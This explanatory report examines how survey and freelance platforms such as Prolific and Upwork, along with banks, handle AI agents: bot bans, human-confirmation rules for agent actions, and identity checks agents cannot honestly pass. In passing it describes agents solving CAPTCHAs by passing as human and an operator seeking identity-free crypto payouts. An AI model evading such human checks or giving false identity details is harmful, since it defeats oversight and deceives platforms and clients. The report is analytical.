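Asking for more personal details can even make the data worse. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults in November 2024 and tried to match them to a national voter file. Only 36% could be matched, mostly because about half had declined to give a name and address. Mercer treated saying yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things, as a sign of careless or dishonest answering. The share of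 respondents who did this rose from 7% to 12% when he removed everyone without a match. The people who had kept their details private were more reliable than those who had shared them, and some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else. Very few of the bogus answers were obviously AI-written, so the finding applies to identity matching in general.

Identity checks make it harder for one operator to open hundreds of accounts. Zhang and colleagues examined how platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to rule out running many agents at scale. That is a considerable benefit, since one person with a chatbot can spoil only a limited number of surveys.

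### What platforms check now, and who pays for mistakes

To find out who answered a particular question, a platform has to look at how they answered it. Prolific forbids AI tools unless a researcher asks for them, and it sells researchers two optional checks, one for AI-written answers to open questions and one for agents taking the whole survey. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* explains that both examine how someone completes a study and ignore the content of the answers. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, says the company introduced the check for agents in February 2026 and refunds researchers twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent.

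Researchers see a high, mixed or low authenticity rating for each submission and decide what to do about it. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes leaving an answer out of the analysis, which does not affect the worker, from rejecting the submission, which withholds the pay and goes on the worker's record. Too many rejections end a worker's access to studies, so Prolific tells researchers not to reject anyone on suspicion alone. Repeated flags can also lead to a temporary ban, which the support team cannot shorten.

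Prolific says it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions. Even that low rate can make a large share of flags wrong, because genuine submissions vastly outnumber AI-assisted ones. If 1% of 10,000 submissions had AI help, as in the chat records, a check that caught all 100 of them would also flag about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. If it caught only half of the assisted submissions, most of its flags would be wrong.

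The workers in the chat-record study made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. If every study had used a check with that error rate, an honest worker would have collected about ten false flags, though in practice many studies don't use the checks. Mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?* warns researchers not to use the check for agents in studies that require accessibility tools, and Prolific acknowledges that such tools can produce a mixed rating. Disabled workers, for whom online tasks can be one of the few kinds of paid work available, may therefore be among those most likely to have to defend answers they wrote themselves.

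So far, workers who use AI have rarely lost money for it. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, almost the same share as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. Most of these submissions came before Prolific introduced its check for agents, and that check is meant to catch programs that take a whole survey, not a person who asks a chatbot about one question.

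## What labour platforms let agents do

Prolific bans AI tools because its clients are paying for human answers. Upwork's clients mostly want finished work, but Upwork still bans most software that acts on its site without permission. In 2026 it also opened an official route for AI agents to find jobs, write bids and hand in work, though a person has to act at several points.

### The general ban on bots

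Upwork bans bots, including any software that sends requests to the site automatically, gathers data there, or works faster or more often than a human could. The ban covers scripts, browser extensions and other companies' services. An agent that takes over a freelancer's browser to search listings and fill in the bid form therefore breaks the rule even if it clicks at human speed, although Upwork would find it harder to spot.

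Anyone who wants to automate part of their work can apply for a key to Upwork's API, which lets other programs exchange data with Upwork. Upwork reviews the account and the proposed use. Key holders still may not send proposals or invitations in bulk, or copy data from the site. Upwork may also flag a key holder whose program reuses login cookies from a browser, reads ordinary web pages instead of using the API, or checks for updates too often.

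Upwork may warn the user, restrict the account temporarily or block it permanently, depending on how serious the breach is and whether the user has been warned before.

### How Upwork opened its site to agents

Upwork first let AI tools help clients. In April 2026, it launched an app inside ChatGPT that drafted job posts and suggested freelancers, then sent clients to Upwork's site to continue. In June 2026, it announced a similar connection to Anthropic's Claude that let clients create a job post without leaving the chat.

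An invitation-only test programme followed on June 30, and this one included freelancers. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. On August 10, 2026, Upwork opened the connection to every client and freelancer at no extra charge. A freelancer's agent can now pick out suitable jobs, draft proposals, pass on messages from clients and submit completed work. A client's agent can post a job, shortlist freelancers, summarise their proposals and prepare an offer.

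An agent can therefore do some things through MCP that would get its user's account restricted if it did them through a browser. Through MCP, the official route, Upwork knows which account an agent is acting for and can limit what the agent does.

### Three classes of action

According to ConductAtlas, the test programme's terms divide agents' actions into three classes. Reading, such as searching for jobs or viewing profiles, needs no confirmation. The "draft-confirm" class covers submitting proposals, sending messages and posting jobs. The agent can write the text on its own, but the user must approve it before it goes out. The "binding" class covers contracts and money, and the user must log in to Upwork and take these actions themselves. An agent may not create, activate or fund a contract. ConductAtlas adds that agents also may not hire or match people autonomously.

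Every proposal, message, job post or invitation that an agent writes must carry a label telling the recipient that an agent wrote it. Users may not remove or hide the label, or claim that a person wrote the text. They own the text on the same terms as text they write themselves.

The label does not cover everything an agent might do. ConductAtlas' list does not include the delivered work, so the shop owner might learn that an agent wrote the proposal but not that it also built her spreadsheet. A freelancer can also paste a chatbot's proposal into Upwork's ordinary form, where there is no connected agent for Upwork to label. If clients distrust labelled proposals, freelancers who use the official route will be at a disadvantage to those who copy and paste. Upwork has not published any figures on how clients respond.

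Users are responsible for everything a connected agent does, as though they had done it themselves. If the agent tells the shop owner that the freelancer has ten years' experience with invoices when she has two, the freelancer has made a false claim. According to ConductAtlas, she would be liable even for an action the agent took without her confirmation. She also has to vouch that the agent is legal to use and that it will not process sensitive categories of personal data through the site unless Upwork specifically allows it.

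These details need some caution because ConductAtlas uses a model to write its summaries. It has withdrawn 11 clauses once listed on its *Upwork Terms of Service* page, after finding that the text it had quoted was not in any copy of the terms it held. The division into three classes is more reliable, since it appears in several ConductAtlas records and fits how Upwork described the public launch.

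It is less clear whether the same terms still apply. A revision on July 7 mostly added section numbers. Upwork changed its terms of service again later that month, but ConductAtlas reports that these changes mainly concerned contract formation, bulk payments and a hiring pilot, not the rules for connected agents. ConductAtlas detected no further changes up to its last capture on October 21. However, Upwork wrote the agent rules for a small test, and they apply only until a user accepts replacement terms. The limits described here are therefore those of the test programme, and Upwork may since have changed some of them for the public version.

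### One bid under these rules

Suppose the freelancer connects an agent to her account and has it bid for the shop owner's $200 spreadsheet job. The table shows how the test programme's rules apply at each stage.

| Stage | What an agent can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | Nothing | The freelancer opens an account, passes any identity check and authorises the agent |
| Finding the job | Search the listings and choose this one | Nothing |
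| Bidding | Write the proposal | The freelancer confirms it |
| Answering questions | Write the replies | The freelancer confirms each one |
| Making the contract | Prepare the offer, if the shop owner has an agent too | The shop owner logs in to send the offer and pay into escrow; the freelancer logs in to accept |
| Doing the work | Build the spreadsheet | Nothing |
| Delivering | Prepare and submit the file | The freelancer probably has to confirm |
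| Releasing the money | Nothing | The shop owner logs in to approve, or does nothing for 14 days |
| Payout | Nothing | The freelancer logs in to withdraw |

Upwork has announced that agents can hand in work, but it is unclear whether the freelancer must confirm this first, because ConductAtlas does not include it among its examples. Rohit Singh, a client whom Upwork quoted at the launch, said that "every action that changes anything" needs his explicit confirmation. If that holds for freelancers too, they must confirm deliveries as well as proposals and messages.

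Once the agent is connected, a freelancer whose client asks no questions only has to confirm the bid, accept the offer, confirm the delivery and withdraw the money. She never has to open the spreadsheet. The shop owner has to make the hire, but if she never reviews the file, Upwork releases the money automatically. A job could therefore go from listing to payout with every required confirmation but without anyone having looked at the work.

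Requiring freelancers to confirm each bid also does little to limit how many they send. A freelancer who spends 30 seconds on each proposal can approve 120 in an hour. At $1.80 in Connects per bid, as in the earlier example, those would cost $216, so the price is likely to limit her bidding more than the confirmation step does.

ConductAtlas also reports that users pay Connects and fees for drafts they reject. This is probably an error, because a rejected draft never becomes a proposal. If it were true, a careless agent could run up costs without submitting any bids.

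### Why Upwork restricts automation

Fraud is the reason with the most evidence behind it. In its transparency report for 2025, published in February 2026, Upwork estimates that its systems stopped about 553,600 suspected scam jobs and 40.5 million suspected scam messages. Users posted just over 2 million jobs that year. Upwork does not reveal how much of the fraud was automated, but a scammer with a bot can write to many more people than one without. Upwork introduced automatic detection of unauthorised bots in 2025 and added more CAPTCHAs at sign-in and phone verification.

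Spam is a problem even when the bidders are honest. If 100 agents each send a well-written proposal to a shop owner who has posted a job, she has to read them all or choose almost at random, and she may never read the proposal a freelancer spent half an hour writing.

Upwork also has income to protect, because it takes a percentage of what clients pay through the site and gets nothing if they pay freelancers elsewhere. It blocks messages meant to direct payment off the platform, and Eurofound notes that it tightened its ban on off-platform communication in September 2025. Software that copies listings and profiles in bulk would make it easier for someone else to match the same clients and freelancers without paying Upwork.

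As AI tools get better at searching and matching, Upwork presents trust as something it can sell. At the August launch, it argued that clients would still need to know who they were dealing with. Every agent therefore works through a user's authenticated account rather than its own, with the same identity checks, escrow and dispute process as before.

### Harmless tools and the ban

The rule also affects people who aren't trying to automate anything important. Upwork lists extensions that can get an account flagged, including ones that refresh a page on a timer, watch a page for changes, load the next page of results in advance or search many sites at once. Someone might have installed one of these for shopping and forgotten about it. Upwork acknowledges that such tools are often promoted as convenient, but it makes no exceptions for them, and using the same tool again leads to another suspension.

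Upwork's temporary restrictions generally stop a freelancer from appearing in searches, submitting proposals or receiving payment until she completes the steps Upwork requires. Using a page-refreshing extension could therefore delay her pay, even for work she did entirely by hand.

Upwork's best defence is that it cannot tell why a program is sending requests. An extension that reloads the job listings every ten seconds sends much the same requests as one that copies them. An exception for harmless tools would also be easy to abuse, since a scraper could be disguised as one. Upwork now lets users see their restrictions and appeal suspensions from a page in their account, which should make mistakes easier to correct.

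Nobody outside the company can tell how often such mistakes happen. Upwork requires the models that screen job posts to be at least 90% accurate before they can trigger minor penalties automatically, and at least 95% accurate before they can block an account permanently. It gives no equivalent figure for detecting bots.

Upwork may also be acting partly out of self-interest. Its list of risky tools includes job-alert extensions, and the same help page advertises instant job alerts as a benefit of Freelancer Plus, its paid membership. That explanation is weaker now that freelancers can ask an agent to look for suitable jobs through the official connection at no extra cost.

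### Agents that try to hire people

Upwork's managers have talked about agents as customers more than as workers. In March 2026 the chief executive, Hayden Brown, described agents that try to create an account on the site and post a job to get help with a task they have been given and cannot finish alone. She called it "a small volume" in Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*. CDO Magazine's *AI Agents Are Posting Job Ads on Upwork* (2026) reports that she also said the agents were not very good at it, because they did not understand the work well enough to explain what they needed.

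By August, Upwork was using this behaviour to promote its MCP connection. Peter Sanborn, then its chief business officer, said the company built the connection partly because agents were "attempting to log into Upwork on their users' behalf". In the company's example, a founder writing software with an AI tool needs someone to test the software. The agent writes the job post, finds candidates and drafts the offer, and the founder does the hiring.

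On November 2, 2026, Upwork announced a public test of Upwork Now, which connects a client or an agent with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately. An account holder is still needed. Under the terms of an earlier pilot, a client needed a minimum balance or a working payment method to send offers to freelancers who had not applied.

Brown told investors on the same day that the value of work started through MCP had grown by more than 150% from September to October. Upwork did not publish the amount for either month. The MCP connection was less than three months old, so the September figure may have been tiny compared with the $914 million of work that went through Upwork in the third quarter.

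Upwork has a clear commercial reason to want agents as clients. AI is shrinking demand for some kinds of work on the site, but Upwork told investors on its second-quarter call in August 2026 that AI was creating demand for others. The value of jobs whose posts asked for AI rose 22% in a year. Brown thought there was more AI-related work than the posts showed, because nearly half of the freelancers in a recent survey described their latest job as AI-related, but only 16% of the posts for those jobs mentioned AI. These figures cover any job that involves AI, such as advising a company on which tools to buy, so they do not show how many jobs agents did.

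Brown favours pairing agents with people to do the work. According to CDO Magazine, Upwork's experiments found that adding a human freelancer raised an agent's task completion rate by 70% or more. If that is a relative increase, an agent that finished 20% of its tasks alone would finish only 34% with help. Upwork sells the human help, so it has an interest in the result.

Upwork seems to expect agents to have a more visible role as workers. Brown said that developers were keen to bring their agents to the site because they could learn from clients' feedback on real jobs. Upwork said in its transparency report that its new reputation system would give better signs of credibility for AI agents, as well as for clients and freelancers. The shop owner would learn more from a public record of an agent's past jobs than from a label showing only that an agent wrote the proposal.

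### Other platforms' limits

Amazon Mechanical Turk barred automated answers on every task. Upwork controls the steps around the work but lets the freelancer and client decide how much AI to use in the work itself.

The large job board Indeed, which mostly advertises ordinary employment, gives agents a narrower role. Its MCP connection lets an agent search for jobs, read the details, look up employers and retrieve the user's work history from their profile. Upwork would class all of this as reading, and none of the listed tools submits an application. The agent gets a link to the application page instead. The user must sign in to Indeed before connecting an agent. Indeed has less need for rules about bids and payments because hiring and payment happen elsewhere.

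RentAHuman lets agents hire people, unlike agent job boards, where the agents are the workers. Agents connect through MCP or an API and post tasks that need a human body, such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. The site holds the payment in escrow. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles across over 100 countries, but a profile shows only that someone signed up, not that they found work there.

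## What identity checks establish, and why an agent has nothing to show

Upwork now lets agents write bids and hand in work, but even there an agent acts through an account that a person opened. To open such an account and get paid through it, a freelancer may face up to seven checks: an email link, a phone code, a CAPTCHA, a government document, a selfie or video call, a tax number, and a bank account in the same name. An agent can pass the email check as itself, but however capable it becomes, it cannot honestly pass the later ones, because they compare the applicant with an official record of a person or company, and agents have no such record.

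### From an email address to a bank account

To confirm an email address, a site sends a message containing a link or code. Using the link or code shows that someone can read mail at that address, but not who they are or how many other addresses they have. An agent with its own inbox can pass this check without pretending to be anyone.

*The Digital Identity Problem for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kristy AI, 2026) is a blog post presented as an AI agent's own account of trying to earn $100, though nobody has confirmed it. The agent signed up by email at Codeberg, a site that hosts code, but it calls every layer of identity above email "a hard wall".

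Upwork may also text or phone the freelancer with a code. Entering it correctly shows that she has access to that number at that moment. In many countries the phone company must record who bought the SIM card, so the police could use the number to trace the buyer, but Upwork does not see that record.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, or a hidden test of how a visitor uses a page, that should be easy for people and hard for programs. It checks whether a person is present, not which person. It depends on what programs can't do, so it proves less as AI improves. In Kristy AI's account, a CAPTCHA stopped the agent from joining GitHub, another site for code. A better agent might have solved it, but it would have been passing as a person, because sites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out.

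The government ID is the first check that points to one person. Upwork requires an ID with a photo, signature, name, date of birth and, unless it is a passport, an address. The country on the ID must match the one on the freelancer's profile. A genuine ID shows that a government has a record of a person with those details, whom a client could sue if a job went badly wrong. But someone other than that person could have uploaded it.

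The selfie or video call deals with that gap. If the live face matches the photographs, the document's owner was probably present that day, but the match doesn't show who uses the account the following week. This is also one of the more intrusive checks. Upwork deletes its own copy of the ID after 30 days, but the outside company that runs the check keeps ID images for up to a year and face images for up to three years.

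A tax number identifies the taxpayer responsible for reporting the income. In its tax interview, Amazon Mechanical Turk asked for the worker's tax status, a permanent address and the name of the individual who would report the income. A valid number shows that a tax authority has a file under that name, but not that this taxpayer did the work or will report the income.

A bank account in the same name lets the platform rely on a check that a bank has already made. The account also gives a court or tax office something to seize. It doesn't show who ends up with the money after the payout. Mechanical Turk did not always require a bank account, since workers outside the United States could take their earnings as Amazon gift cards.

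### Who requires the checks, and why

Many of these checks are platform policy. Upwork uses one to confirm that applicants for US-only jobs are in the United States. It does not require every check of every freelancer. Those who want to verify their identity before Upwork asks can pay 35 Connects, or $5.25, for a badge. Platforms have much more freedom than banks to relax their policies for agents, and Upwork has already done so by opening an official route around its ban on bots.

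The rules for banks follow an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments agree on measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its Recommendations, FATF (2012) tells countries to forbid anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. Under the standard, banks should verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent documents or data, and refuse the account if they cannot. They should also keep records for at least five years, in enough detail for prosecutors to reconstruct individual transactions. Each country has to write the standard into its own law. FATF last amended the standard in June 2026.

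FATF's 2025 edition sets a threshold of 15,000 dollars or euros for one-off transactions by people who are not regular customers, but no minimum for opening an account. A bank therefore has to identify even a freelancer who opens an account for a single payout of $180, although it may check less thoroughly where it sees little risk.

In the United States, the federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires a bank to have reasonable grounds to believe it knows each customer's true identity. Before opening an account, the bank must generally collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then verify these details within a reasonable time, check whether the customer is on any official list of known or suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying details for five years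 after the account closes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will set common rules for banks and many other businesses. It applies from July 2027, according to *Remote onboarding of new customers*, a law-firm note from In Principle. It requires more customer details than the American rules do. Under the article headed *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners*, a bank must record an individual's name, birth date, address, place of birth and nationalities. It must also identify anyone who claims to act for the customer.

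Another article of the regulation may matter more once agents operate bank accounts. It requires a check whenever a bank doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for them (European Union, 2024). A bank that noticed an agent running a customer's account might well have that doubt.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has proposed that banks normally use a government-recognised electronic ID to verify customers who sign up remotely. Under the draft in AMLA's *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), a bank could use an identity document instead if no suitable electronic ID were available. AMLA published the draft in February 2026, and the European Commission may still change it.

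These duties are also spreading to cryptocurrency businesses. FATF wants countries to license or register companies that handle virtual assets and apply anti-money-laundering rules to them. In June 2026, four US banking regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, jointly proposed the *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). It would set a customer identification rule for issuers of payment stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

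Platforms collect tax numbers for a different purpose, since they may have to report what they pay. The IRS (2025) confirmed in October that a platform has to file Form 1099-K only when its payments to one payee exceed both $20,000 and 200 transactions. A freelancer who did only $200 jobs would have to complete 201 of them, worth $40,200, before the federal rule required a report. Her earnings are generally taxable even when no form is due, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *I received a Form 1099-K*.

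The EU's equivalent, a 2021 directive known as DAC7, makes platforms collect the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who sell through them and report their earnings to a national tax authority. As adopted, it exempts small sellers of goods but not small sellers of services.

### What an agent could put on the form

The table below applies the American rule to three applicants at a US bank: the freelancer who made the shop owner's spreadsheet, a small company, and an agent applying in its own name. It shows what each could truthfully give the bank.

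| What the bank asks for | The freelancer | A company | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name on her ID | The name on its registration | Whatever its operator called it |
| Date of birth | Hers | Not required | None |
| Address | Her home or workplace | Its office or another physical location | Perhaps the building that houses the servers |
| Identification number | Her taxpayer number | Its taxpayer number | None |
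| Document, if the bank uses one | Driving licence or passport | Articles of incorporation or a business licence | None |

The address is the only unclear case. An agent runs on computers that have a physical location, but they usually belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers. A letter or court summons sent there would not reach anyone responsible for the agent.

The rule lets a bank verify a customer without documents. The bank may instead contact the customer, compare her details with a credit agency's file or a public database, ask another financial institution for a reference, or obtain a financial statement. This helps a person whose passport has expired, because other institutions already have information about her. It helps an agent much less, because the bank could contact the agent and might get a prompt and sensible reply, but would have nothing to compare the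 reply with.

An agent also faces an earlier obstacle. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* explains that the rule applies to a "customer", which generally means a person. In law, "person" covers more than human beings, and the rule itself mentions corporations, partnerships and trusts. The European regulation provides for individuals, legal entities, trustees and other organisations that have legal capacity under national law. An agent could enter that last category, the closest to a catch-all, only if a country counted it as an organisation and gave it legal capacity.

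An agent that could complete any form and hold a fluent conversation on a video call would still have no date of birth or taxpayer number to give a bank. If it gave its operator's details with permission, the bank would be identifying the operator, who would then be the customer. Any other name and number it gave would be false.

The obstacle is legal, so better AI models will not remove it. If a legislature set up a register of agents and told banks to accept its numbers, even a very simple program could pass an identity check by giving the right number.

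A useful register would still have to link agents to people. If a bank checked only an agent's name against the terrorist lists, it would learn almost nothing, because someone on a list could run an agent under any name. Tax and lawsuits also need somebody who can pay. Agent credentials are one attempt to provide this link. They are digitally signed statements of whom an agent acts for and within what limits.

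Digital identity documents have so far not given agents anything to show. In September 2026, FinCEN (2026) and the US banking regulators confirmed that banks may accept mobile driving licences and similar government credentials if they meet the existing rule. The regulators define a verifiable digital credential as signed data about an individual, tied to a device and unlocked by something like a PIN or a fingerprint. Software can read such a credential more easily than a plastic card, but the credential still describes a human being.

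The consulting firm KPMG similarly says in *Your money, their agent* that US law has no special exemption for agents yet, and that firms should assume the existing rules apply. It also advises firms to find out who built and operates an agent and what the agent is allowed to do, in addition to identifying the customer. This suggests that even a bank keen to serve agents would need a person or company as the account holder.

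### Companies pass without being human

One could object that companies, which have no face or birthday, open bank accounts every day. If the law can create one kind of artificial customer, the checks cannot require customers to be human.

The reply is right that a customer need not be human. But a company passes because a state has registered it, and it can own property, owe tax and be a defendant in its own name. FinCEN's rules also require banks to "obtain, verify, and record the identities" of a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it (FinCEN, *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs*, 2026).

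According to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners from the council of federal banking regulators (FFIEC), the bank must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one individual who controls it. No more than four people can each own 25%, so the total is between one and five. If five partners each own 20%, none reaches the ownership threshold, but the bank must still identify someone in control.

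The European regulation also requires banks to identify a company's human owners. If a bank has tried everything and cannot find one, it must record this and identify the company's senior managers instead. It must also verify the managers' identities, unless doing so might alert the customer to the bank's suspicions.

An operator can therefore put a company's name on the account instead of their own, but the bank will still ask for the identity of at least one person, even if the company leaves its daily decisions to software. The check establishes that this person exists and has some legal connection to the company, but not that they know what the agent is doing.

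The US government has been relaxing parts of this system. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently ended a separate requirement for American companies to report their owners to the government, and said it would delete the reports it already had, according to Newsroom America. Banks kept their own duty to identify owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). Without those reports, the government has one less record to check against what a company tells its bank.

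Since February 2026, banks have also no longer had to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. On November 17, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule itself. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that asking a customer for the same information again has little value. Banks would still have to identify the owners when a company opens its first account, so an operator could not use the change to open that account without naming anyone.

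### People who cannot show their papers

Some human workers fail these checks too. A refugee who left home without a passport has a birth date and a nationality but may be unable to prove either. Unlike an agent, she could pass if an authority issued her a document. Until then, the checks can keep her from work she is able to do.

Upwork accepts certain papers from refugees and asylum seekers, including documents from the UN refugee agency. But it rejects temporary paper IDs, photocopies and expired documents, so a worker waiting for a replacement card may have to stop bidding. If she misses the verification deadline, Upwork deletes her active proposals without refunding the Connects she spent on them. Amazon Mechanical Turk was stricter and treated a failed identity check as final.

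Banking rules make some allowances for people in this position. A US bank must have a procedure for customers who cannot present a current photo ID, and someone with no street address can give the address of a relative or another contact. The EU regulation does not exempt homeless or otherwise vulnerable people from its list of required details, but the draft standards reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* would let banks obtain those details by "other credible means".

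International policy has moved in the same direction. In February 2025, FATF revised its standard to require countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where risks are lower. It published guidance that June, and AML Analytics' *FATF publishes new guidance on financial inclusion and AML/CFT measures* (2025) describes the guidance's aim as keeping the controls from unintentionally excluding people with little or no access to financial services.

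US policy has become less accommodating to immigrants without permission to work. Many of them use an individual taxpayer identification number, or ITIN, which the IRS issues to people who must file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint advisory on "non-work authorized populations". Debevoise's *Advisory on Financial Crime Risks Posed by “Non-Work Authorized Populations”* (2026) explains that the joint advisory did not change the identification requirements but encouraged banks to look more closely at customers who present ITINs.

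The November proposal would go further and stop banks from accepting an ITIN in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. According to WilmerHale, it would not change the separate rules for identifying individual customers. A freelancer could therefore still use an ITIN to open a personal account, but might be unable to open one for a company she owned. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

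## How pay reaches a bank account, and where agents' earnings have stopped

A freelancer who has passed the identity checks still has to wait for her money. For the $200 job, the money goes from the shop owner's card into escrow, then to her Upwork balance, and finally to her bank account. Software can start most of these transfers once a verified person has set them up. Operators who had agents try to earn money without this setup have mostly ended up with little or nothing to spend.

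### From the client's card to the freelancer's bank

The shop owner would pay a total of about $207 to $231 for the $200 job. According to Acquaint Softtech's *How much does Upwork actually cost a client in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, clients on Upwork's Basic plan pay a fee of up to 7.99%, or 3% for eligible American clients who pay from a bank account, plus $0.99 to $14.99 to start each new contract.

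Upwork's *How to get paid on Upwork* lists bank transfers, PayPal, Payoneer outside the United States and M-Pesa in Kenya. A newly added withdrawal method takes three days to become active. Transfers to an American bank are free for freelancers with a US tax address and have cost others $2.99 each since September 2026. A wire costs $50, more than a quarter of the $180 left after Upwork's fee.

| Movement of the money | What starts it | Wait | Cost on a $200 job |
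|---|---|---|---|
| Card to escrow | The shop owner logs in and sends the offer | None | $7 to $31 in client fees |
| Escrow to pending balance | The shop owner approves the work, or 14 days pass | Up to 14 days | $20, if the service fee is 10% |
| Pending to available balance | Upwork's system | 5 days | None |
| Available balance to bank | The freelancer logs in, or a schedule she set earlier | Depends on the method | $0 to $50 |

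ConductAtlas reports that a connected agent cannot move money, but the freelancer can schedule automatic withdrawals once and never log in to withdraw again. If the shop owner never reviews the spreadsheet either, the $180 moves from escrow to the bank on timers alone.

Those timers work only if the bank account is in an acceptable name. Upwork requires the freelancer to be an account holder or authorised signer, or to show that the business that owns the account has authorised her. It allows for nicknames, joint accounts and transgender freelancers who have been unable to change their legal names, and it approves common variations, such as Bob for Robert, within 48 hours. Each exception still connects the account to a particular person.

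For hourly work, Upwork bills the client every week, and the freelancer can withdraw the money ten days after the week ends. New workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also had to wait at least ten days from their first task before they could transfer any earnings.

Card payments can also be reversed. A client who dislikes the work, or wants it for free, can ask her bank for a chargeback. Upwork contests these requests and suspends clients who make them, but the bank makes the final decision, according to Upwork's *What happens when your client files a chargeback*. The freelancer keeps the money if the job qualifies for payment protection. Upwork may refuse that protection if the work does not match the agreed scope or the freelancer delivered it outside the proper submission form. An operator who submits an agent's work without reading it could easily lose protection because the work doesn't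 match the scope.

The freelancer cannot cancel a withdrawal once it has started, so her money may already have left Upwork when the client's bank reverses the payment. Upwork then has to recover the money from her or bear the loss. This gives a platform a commercial reason to know who its workers are, on top of any legal duty. It might recover $180 from a named person who wants to keep working on the site, but it is very unlikely to recover it from a program with an anonymous wallet.

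### Four lawful routes for an agent's earnings

The simplest way to collect an agent's earnings is through its operator's own account. Upwork and the bank both treat the operator as the person who was paid, although who legally owns the earnings is a separate question. This method needs no new kind of account, and the bank's records would not show that an agent did the work.

A company account lets the operator keep this income apart from her own. Before paying into one, Upwork may ask for her personal ID and proof of her connection to the company, such as a business licence with both names on it. The company could also register as an agency, but under Upwork's *Work for an Agency* rules, only a business manager can accept an offer, so even a company with ten agents would still need someone in that role.

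Smaller platforms often use a payout service, which checks the workers and sends them their money. Several agent job boards have chosen Stripe Connect, from the payments company Stripe. For an American company, Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* lists the typical requirements as the business's name, address and tax number, and details of its owners and the person opening the account. For an individual in the United States, the first check uses a legal name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number, according to Stripe's *Guidance for platforms on collecting PII from their connected accounts*.

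Stripe lets platforms collect these details in stages. A worker can start with only a few, and Stripe asks for more after a certain time or volume of payments. If the worker does not supply them, Stripe pauses payouts. An agent could therefore win and complete several jobs before its operator discovered that the account still needed a verified owner.

Paying in stablecoins postpones the identity check even further. The client's payment goes into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent's software controls, and nobody needs an ID to create one. But an operator who wants dollars has to exchange the coins, and large exchanges require customers to identify themselves. In *AI Agents and GitHub Bounties*, Jesse describes running into this requirement at Binance, Coinbase and OKX while trying to have an agent earn money without any identity check. Such checks blocked 60% to 70% of the cryptocurrency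 opportunities the agent found.

Some companies now combine the two systems in one product. In April 2026, the payments company Infinite launched accounts that work with both ordinary bank transfers and stablecoins (Infinite, 2026). Erebor, a chartered American bank, holds the deposits, so the usual duty to identify customers still applies.

An agent can avoid the exchange only by spending its stablecoins directly, for example on computing time from a company that accepts them. That might suit an agent set up to pay its own running costs, but not an operator who needs the money for rent.

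### What a "bank account for agents" is

In April 2026, the American financial technology company Meow announced a platform that lets agents open and manage business bank accounts "on behalf of users" (Meow, 2026). The customer is the user's business rather than the agent, which resolves most of the legal question.

Some of the publicity could lead a reader to conclude that the agent itself has passed an identity check. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, an announcement on Meow's site, lists completing the KYC check among the things an agent can do, along with issuing cards, paying contractors and sending wires. Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* (2026) repeats the list and adds, "No dashboard. No login." Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent* is more careful, and has the agent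 "help you complete" the checks on the person and the business. The agent handles the application using its user's details.

By default, the agent cannot move money on its own. The owner decides whether it may send transfers or use cards, and can set limits per transaction and per day. The agent never receives the account number. The owner can approve payment requests in a chat or by text message. Crawford says the permissions are adjustable but also that nothing moves without approval, so it is unclear whether an owner can let the agent make small payments unsupervised.

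By August, Meow was describing the product more modestly. Its *AI Agent Banking Is Here* (2026) states that agent banking "is not a separate category of bank account". An operator with a registered company may still find it useful, since her agent could send an invoice, notice when the client paid and prepare a payment for its own cloud computing.

### Why most agent payment tools are for spending

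Most of the new payment tools for agents help them buy things. Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* gives the example of a smart fridge that orders groceries for a household without unrestricted access to the household's card. Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* describes a way for shops to make their products visible to agents.

Letting an agent spend money is easier than letting it earn money. The household already has a card in a verified name, so the payment company only has to limit what the agent can do with it. An agent that earns money needs somewhere to receive it, which a card with a spending limit doesn't provide.

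Tools for earning money from an agent exist, but they are built for businesses that sell services. Stripe's billing software measures how much customers use an AI product and invoices them. A developer could use it to charge clients for an agent's work, but the developer would be the seller and would have to open the account.

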